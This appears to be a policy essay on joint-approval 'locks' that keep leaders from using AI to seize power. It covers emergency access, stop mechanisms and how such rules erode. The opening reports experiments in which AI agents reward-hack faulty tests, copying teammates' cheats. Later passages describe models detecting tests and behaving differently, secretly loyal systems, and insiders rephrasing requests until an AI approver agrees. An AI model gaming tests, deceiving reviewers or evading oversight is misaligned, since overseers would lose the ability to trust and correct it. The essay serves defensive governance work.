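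*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In most of them, agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by breaking its instructions, but it could also fail honestly or report the fault. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

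An AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too, even though nearly every cheat was labeled as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a method that worked. Human keyholders need to see what their colleagues have refused, but a company should probably keep the details of those refusals from AI agents that prepare requests.

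Warnings helped most when they came early. In an experiment where the record didn't label the cheat as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. In another, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. A keyholder's objection should therefore reach the others before they approve anything. The agents were solving small programming puzzles, and most ran on a single OpenAI model, so these rates may not hold for other tasks or models.

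Vaid's reviewer looked for a clearly defined violation in a short piece of code, while the reviewers in the sepsis experiment had to notice harm that appeared only when the parts worked together. AI therefore seems better suited to checking whether a request breaks a specific rule than to deciding whether the request is wise.

Using several copies of the same model as approvers adds little protection. They have the same weights, so an argument that deceives one will probably deceive the others, and a hidden loyalty in one will be in all of them. Running the copies separately may catch occasional slips but not these shared faults. An insider with access to the model could also test a request in private, rewording it a thousand times until a copy approved it, which would arouse suspicion if tried on a human keyholder.

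Models from different developers would be more independent. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, while several OpenAI models often copied the cheat. But different models may still share training data and mistakes. Letting an AI reviewer delay a request would be safer than counting its approval toward the threshold. People could then override a false alarm with one more human signature than usual, and a deceived or corrupted AI could not supply a missing approval.

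### Models that refuse to help seize power

A model trained to refuse to help anyone seize power could stop a plot that no keyholder noticed. Developers can also test a model far more thoroughly than a person, by giving it thousands of fictional orders from presidents, generals and their own executives.

Those tests have limits. A capable model may recognize a test and behave differently outside it. It may also refuse a lawful order that resembles an unlawful one, or help with a plot that someone has divided into innocent-looking tasks. If the model refuses a plotter's request, the plotter can rephrase it and try again, unless the system reports the refusal to someone the plotter doesn't control.

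The developer also effectively keeps a key, because it can retrain the model to make exceptions. The model's refusals may therefore constrain customers, employees and perhaps a president, but not the developer's chief executive, unless retraining needs joint approval and the keyholders test the new version themselves. The refusals are a useful additional safeguard, but they can't replace human keyholders in approving changes to the model itself.

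### Working practices

Whoever runs the approval system should brief the keyholders separately. The requester can explain the request to all of them, but at least one should also hear from someone assigned to argue against it, and another should inspect the original files. Horowitz's audit shows why inspecting the files matters, since he found the errors by comparing the applications with the evidence behind them. Each keyholder should record a provisional decision before they meet, so that discussion can still correct mistakes and an auditor can see who changed their mind.

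Keyholders should also write down their reasons. British commissioners must do so when they refuse a warrant, which makes refusing more work than approving. For a dangerous act, approving should require at least as much explanation as refusing. A useful explanation would cover what the keyholder checked, what could go wrong and what new information would change the decision. If three keyholders submit nearly identical paragraphs, an auditor should ask whether any of them reviewed the request.

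Rotating keyholders makes it harder to build a corrupt relationship. In a 2004 experiment, the economist Klaus Abbink found significantly less bribery when he paired bribers with different officials each round than when the same pairs stayed together. But the trial in which independent checks helped only experienced nurses suggests that a company should rotate requests among trained keyholders rather than keep replacing them with beginners.

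Planting flawed requests is the best way to find out whether keyholders are checking. In 2015, news organizations reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A company could submit a change with a concealed fault, or a request whose stated purpose did not match its code. If a keyholder caught all of 20 such requests, the company could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones. Catching all of 60 would bring that figure below 5%. For rare acts, the tests would then outnumber real requests, which would also keep keyholders used to finding something wrong.

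The tests create a danger, because a plotter could tell keyholders that a real request is a drill. Keyholders should therefore treat every request as real, and nobody should be able to exempt a request by calling it a test. An outside auditor could design the tests and use harmless files, so that approving a test request by mistake would do no damage.

None of this will work if keyholders are worse off for refusing than for approving. They need fixed pay that doesn't depend on their decisions, and protection from disputed dismissals like those of the three OpenAI researchers. The system could also hide individual votes from the person making the request, for example by using a threshold signature, with an outside auditor keeping a sealed record of the votes. A chief executive would then learn that the request had failed but not whom to punish, and the auditor could still hold keyholders responsible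 for a bad approval.

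## Handling emergencies and keeping the rule in force

Keyholders will sometimes be asleep, on a plane or cut off by a network failure when someone has a good reason to act at once. If the rule has no emergency procedure, people will improvise a workaround in the first real emergency and may keep using that workaround afterwards. But a plotter will look first at any emergency procedure the rule does include.

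### When nobody answers

When too few keyholders respond, a lock can either stay shut or open for whoever is present. Staying shut can block legitimate users, as happened to the cryptographers who lost a key and had to rerun their election. Opening is dangerous because a plotter can cut the keyholders' phone lines instead of corrupting anyone. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a 5% chance of silencing the keyholders would raise the risk of a wrongful act under a 3-of-5 rule from 0.0086 to about 0.058, as much as a 5% chance of controlling them all would.

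A compromise is to require fewer approvals after a delay. For example, if the three required keyholders haven't all answered within 72 hours, two could be enough. The system would alert everyone on the list and an outside body when the waiting period began, so a plotter would have to keep people out of contact for three days after the alert. The plan by Gronlund and her colleagues for nuclear strikes is quicker, since authority would return to the president alone after a reasonable time. That suits a weapon meant for retaliation but would suit an AI system badly, because a president is well placed to make a keyholder unreachable.

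The choice should depend on how much harm a day's delay would do. Copying weights out of a company, or changing whom a model obeys, can nearly always wait, so those locks should stay shut. Keeping a system running can be more urgent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, notes that expiring chip licences stop the machines by default. If a hospital depended on those machines, a lost connection to the keyholders could harm patients. A grace period for work already approved would help, and Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is down.

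Defence against a surprise attack is harder to provide for, because the attack may be what silences the keyholders.

### Advance authority for nuclear commanders

American planners faced this problem in the 1950s. If Soviet missiles had killed the president or destroyed his communications, the rule that only he could release nuclear weapons might have prevented any retaliation.

To prepare for emergencies, Eisenhower gave commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice known as predelegation. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the practice from the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. He approved a broader authorization in May 1957, and officials were still revising the detailed instructions three years later.

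The instructions covered a few senior officers, including the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They described the attacks that would justify a nuclear response, such as a submarine firing missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, reproduced by the Office of the Historian, sets two conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States must have occurred, confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs must be impossible. Censors removed the lines about what should happen next.

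Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself because he worried that an officer might assume the authority by accident or on false information. He said that giving it to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

An emergency procedure for AI could copy most of these limits: a short list of authorized people, written triggers, and an end to the emergency authority as soon as normal control returns. It should avoid two weaknesses. The commander who would use the authority also had to judge whether the emergency was real. The triggers were also broader than the survival argument required, because they mostly didn't distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad. Burr notes that the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first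 if conventional forces overwhelmed his troops.

Finally, outsiders couldn't object to an arrangement they didn't know about. The instructions became known only in the early 1980s, and the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) calls them one of the Cold War's deepest secrets. Secrecy also reduced the arrangement's deterrent value, because an enemy who doesn't know that commanders can retaliate alone has less reason to fear retaliation.

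Advance authority for AI weapons should therefore cover only defence against an attack that independent sensors confirm, and the government should publish the conditions for using it. Keyholders could meet much of the same need, without giving anyone general authority, by approving specific operations beforehand with fixed limits on area and time.

### Stopping should be easier than starting

Some emergencies call for stopping a system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives the examples of a data centre running a rogue AI and one where a criminal is using AI for a large cyberattack. *Axient* (2026), a design for a blockchain-based financial market, lets a guardian pause all risky operations at once, but restarting them takes a formal decision that waits in a queue before it takes effect. The pause can leave traders free to reduce their risks.

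Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, measured how much time extra approvals added to 52 emergency interventions in cryptocurrency systems. Fixed groups of keyholders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, delegated councils in 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes in days or weeks. The councils still scored better than the fixed groups on containment, 54% against 38%, though there were only nine council cases and they may have been easier. An hour's delay could matter a great deal if an AI is breaking into other companies' servers, but hardly at all if the concern is a training run with a month left.

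Letting any keyholder stop a system alone is fast, but each of them could misuse that power for gain. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider requiring unanimous consent for a shutdown and letting any single party order one. They warn that someone could abuse the threat of shutting down an AI that a society depends on. Only secure and trustworthy institutions should therefore have that power, and they should lose it if others suspect abuse. According to Elem and Talmon, the cryptocurrency system MakerDAO retired its emergency shutdown partly because someone might have triggered it maliciously.

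If each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, there is a 41% chance that at least one could use a one-person stop for extortion. Suppose instead that one keyholder can stop a system for a day, two can stop it for up to a week, and three can stop it for longer. The chance that enough keyholders are corrupt falls to 8% for a stop that needs two people and below 1% for one that needs three. A threat to cause one day's delay is worth much less than a threat to end a project. Each keyholder should be able to use the one-day stop only once for the same complaint, or one person could renew it every day.

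Stopping an army's machines even briefly can be dangerous. In Davidson's scenario, a plotter with 10% of the machines wins if the other 90% do nothing, and a corrupt keyholder with a stop button could ensure that. It might be safe to let one person stop an attack abroad, but not the forces that defend the capital.

People can also fail to stop a system because each of them leaves it to someone else. Perez describes the death of a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. An organization that gives five people the power to stop a system should also decide which of them is on duty.

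Pressing the button may not be enough to stop an AI agent, either. Perez lists six places to interrupt one: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies may control these, and instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. Keyholders need a plan that covers several of these places, and they should test it before relying on it.

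Perez found no law that specifies who may authorize an AI system's return to service, or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the secretary would have to answer within five days. The order would stay in effect in the meantime. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. But the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting the system, and it gives this power to one official whom the president can dismiss. Perez would require every emergency order to state its reasons, expire soon unless officials show again that it is necessary, and specify who can certify that the system may restart.

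### Breaking the glass

Engineers call emergency access "breakglass", after fire alarms that sit behind a pane of glass. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe Google's approach and recommend restricting breakglass to the team responsible for keeping a service running, and in some cases to particular rooms with extra physical security. The team should test it regularly and monitor every use. Google usually has coworkers review the uses, since they know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly uses breakglass to reach something they don't need.

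Emergency access usually gives broad powers, so the log may show that an engineer opened a session without showing clearly what they did in it. It helps if the person affected can see the log too. During an outage, Google Cloud's engineers can access a customer's data without the customer's approval, but for supported services the customer can see logs of the access.

A case from April 2026 shows how much power an emergency procedure can give. After a $292 million cryptocurrency theft, some of the stolen money was on a network called Arbitrum. Any nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's security council, acting together, can change the network's core software immediately. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council installed a function that could issue a transaction in someone else's name, used it to move the thief's funds to a frozen address, and then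 restored the original software. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that only a further Arbitrum governance decision can release the money.

Most users who commented on the announcement welcomed the result. But several objected that Arbitrum had published no criteria for using the power, and one pointed out that no technical limit restricted it to recovering stolen funds. The council was acting as the administrator, which let it do much more than any single emergency requires.

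An AI company could give its emergency procedure narrower limits:

1. A written rule names the emergencies that qualify and the acts it permits. It never permits copying weights out of the company, changing the list of keyholders or switching off the log.
2. Two keyholders must still agree. If the regular ones don't answer, reserve keyholders on a duty rota take their place.
3. Before access opens, the system notifies every keyholder and an outside auditor. The people requesting access can't suppress the notice.
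4. Access ends after 24 hours, and only the normal number of keyholders can extend it.
5. Within a week, people who took no part compare the log with the stated reason, decide which changes to reverse, and report the use to the board or a regulator.

These limits must make up for the lower threshold. Requiring two of five keyholders instead of three raises the chance of wrongful approval from 0.0086 to 0.081. A plotter will choose the easier route if it permits the same act.

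### Emergencies that never end

Expiry dates do little if the person who benefits from an emergency can renew it. Little, writing for the History Channel's website, reports that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the Act requires public notice, ends each emergency after a year by default, and gives Congress a way to overturn it.

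Presidents have kept national emergencies in force by renewing them. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* begins with an emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979 and renewed in November 2025. Congress also lost much of its power to end emergencies after a 1983 Supreme Court decision. It now needs a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. An analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and the start of Donald Trump's second term, and that Trump was already declaring them much faster in 2025.

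Other rules can come to depend on an emergency. Israel has renewed its state of emergency repeatedly since 1948, and Elem and Talmon note that some Israeli legal provisions may lapse if the emergency ends. Similarly, if a company's engineers used emergency access for every urgent repair, and the company planned its releases around those repairs, restoring the normal rule would disrupt the business.

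South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to renew over time. It lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension takes a majority of members, and later ones take 60%. A company could similarly close its emergency route after three uses in a year until the normal number of keyholders voted to reopen it. Frequent use may have an innocent explanation. Barrett and colleagues treat it as a sign that the ordinary procedure lacks a safe way to do something people need to do, and it is better to add one than to keep using the emergency route.

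### How a leader could end the rule

Repeal is often the easiest way to remove a safeguard. Forethought points out that the Pentagon could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any point, and a chief executive may be able to withdraw a company policy just as easily. Changing the rule should therefore require at least as many approvals, from the same groups, as the acts it governs. Otherwise, a plotter who can't persuade three of five keyholders could seek a simple majority on the board to repeal the rule. The rule is harder to repeal if it is written into a statute, which takes an act of Congress to undo, or a contract, which the other party must agree to change.

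A safeguard with an expiry date can end without anyone repealing it. Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading system, had limited the period in which its team could pause each pool of money. When thieves attacked in November 2025, the team could pause only the pools where that period was still running, as Elem and Talmon recount. Exceptions to a rule should expire, but the power to stop a harmful act should stay in force even if nobody has needed it lately.

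A leader who wants to attract less attention can keep the rule and replace the keyholders. This takes longer if appointments are delayed, if outsiders control vacancies, and if keyholders have a reason to defend their position. James Madison argued in 1788 that officials would resist encroachment if their own ambitions were tied to the powers of their office. A legislative committee that receives secret briefings because it has a key will not want to lose that key. But keyholders may also defend the arrangement after it has stopped being useful.

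If the keyholders refuse to approve an action, the leader can order the administrator to change the lock. This is much harder if other organizations hold parts of the lock. When the machines accept only signatures made with an outside body's share of the key, the leader's engineers have to alter the check on every machine. Changes to the lock should also wait in a public queue for a couple of weeks, like the restart decision in Axient.

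Alarms help if the administrator can't silence them. Forethought suggests saving a model's hash in several safe places immediately after training and regularly checking that the model still matches it. Each outside keyholder could also expect a signed daily report from the lock and raise the alarm if one doesn't arrive.

The leader could instead build a second system outside the lock, perhaps by training on unlicensed chips or by exempting a few military units. A second system needs machines, electricity and buildings, which inspectors can look for. Rival developers also reduce what the leader would gain from it. Forethought notes that if several projects have similar capabilities, their AI systems can monitor one another in important settings, which limits the harm that one project's secretly loyal systems can do. Rivals help little if the hidden system is far more capable than theirs.

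### Building the lock while people are still needed

Today, a leader needs other people's help to remove a lock or build a system outside it. If the work takes 20 engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If AI does most of the work and only two engineers are needed, that chance falls to 19%.

Forethought argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup. It also argues that even powerful leaders have a reason to accept limits while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. For example, a company that might lose the AI race gains from a rule that binds the winner. This reason weakens once one leader is clearly ahead.

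The first argument has a gap, because needing many people to install a lock doesn't protect it afterwards. If a hundred engineers built it in 2027, AI agents might be able to remove it a few years later. An early lock therefore has to cover the AI models that could remove it. The company would need the keyholders' approval to lift a model's limits or to retrain the models that do its engineering, and the developers would have to train those models not to alter the lock without valid signatures. If the lock covered only copying the weights, the chief executive could still use the models inside the company to remove it.

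Rules written early may lock in poor choices, since nobody knows which acts will matter most in five years, and a mistake in a chip is much harder to correct than one in a contract. This is a reason to make only part of the rule hard to change. The number of approvals and the method of amendment could be firm, while the list of acts that need approval would be easy to lengthen and hard to shorten. But a long list can bring back approval fatigue, so the keyholders would need some way to remove acts that turned out not to matter.

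Early rules could also entrench today's leaders, because the obvious candidates for keyholders in 2026 come from governments and companies that are already powerful. This danger, like that of a cartel of keyholders, is smaller if the first locks cover only those companies' own models.

The objection that early rules bind only the cautious is harder to answer. A chief executive who volunteers for a two-person rule is probably not the one who most needs it, and a general who insists on joint control of his robots is unlikely to be plotting to seize power. Rules that barely slow work reduce the disadvantage to those who adopt them. Forethought acknowledges that rules that greatly reduce productivity are harder to introduce and easier for power-seekers to remove, so requiring a second approval for a few rare acts has a better chance of lasting than slowing every experiment. But only a law or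 a binding agreement would bind those who are unwilling to adopt the rule themselves.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that governments may not be concerned enough to act until there is an emergency, and Forethought wants proposals ready for the legislative openings that crises create. Having a draft ready is sensible because leaders also ask for more power in a crisis, and without one the president's own staff may write the rule's exceptions.

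The timing argument justifies starting now with a few cheap locks on the largest developers and on armed robots. It is weaker for putting locks in every advanced chip, because the designs for those locks are still immature and a mistake could last for years.

### When a lock enforces itself

A lock is self-enforcing if the locked action requires something only the keyholders have, the leader can't replace it in time, and nobody under the leader's command can change the lock unnoticed. Encrypting a model and properly splitting the key among several people can meet these conditions when the person trying to get around the lock is an engineer. It can also meet them when that person is the chief executive, if outsiders hold enough of the key shares and the executive can't get an unencrypted copy. Once the model is running, the machines have to enforce the limits, and the conditions are much harder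 to meet.

These conditions are even harder to meet against a head of state, who can send police to a keyholder's home. The lock then depends on whether the police obey, whether a court intervenes and whether anyone heeds the court.

In South Korea, the president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly demand its end, so 151 of the 300 members can order a stop. Soldiers entered the Assembly's grounds, but 190 members got into the chamber, some by climbing fences. About two and a half hours after the declaration, they voted unanimously to end martial law, and the government lifted it before dawn. No mechanism enforced the vote. It succeeded partly because soldiers and police didn't keep enough members out, and robots under the president's sole control might have kept them out.

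A joint-approval requirement built into those robots could have kept the doors open long enough for the Assembly to vote. If the president had ignored the vote and ordered engineers to remove the requirement, whether it stayed in force would have depended on the engineers, the courts and the remaining human soldiers.
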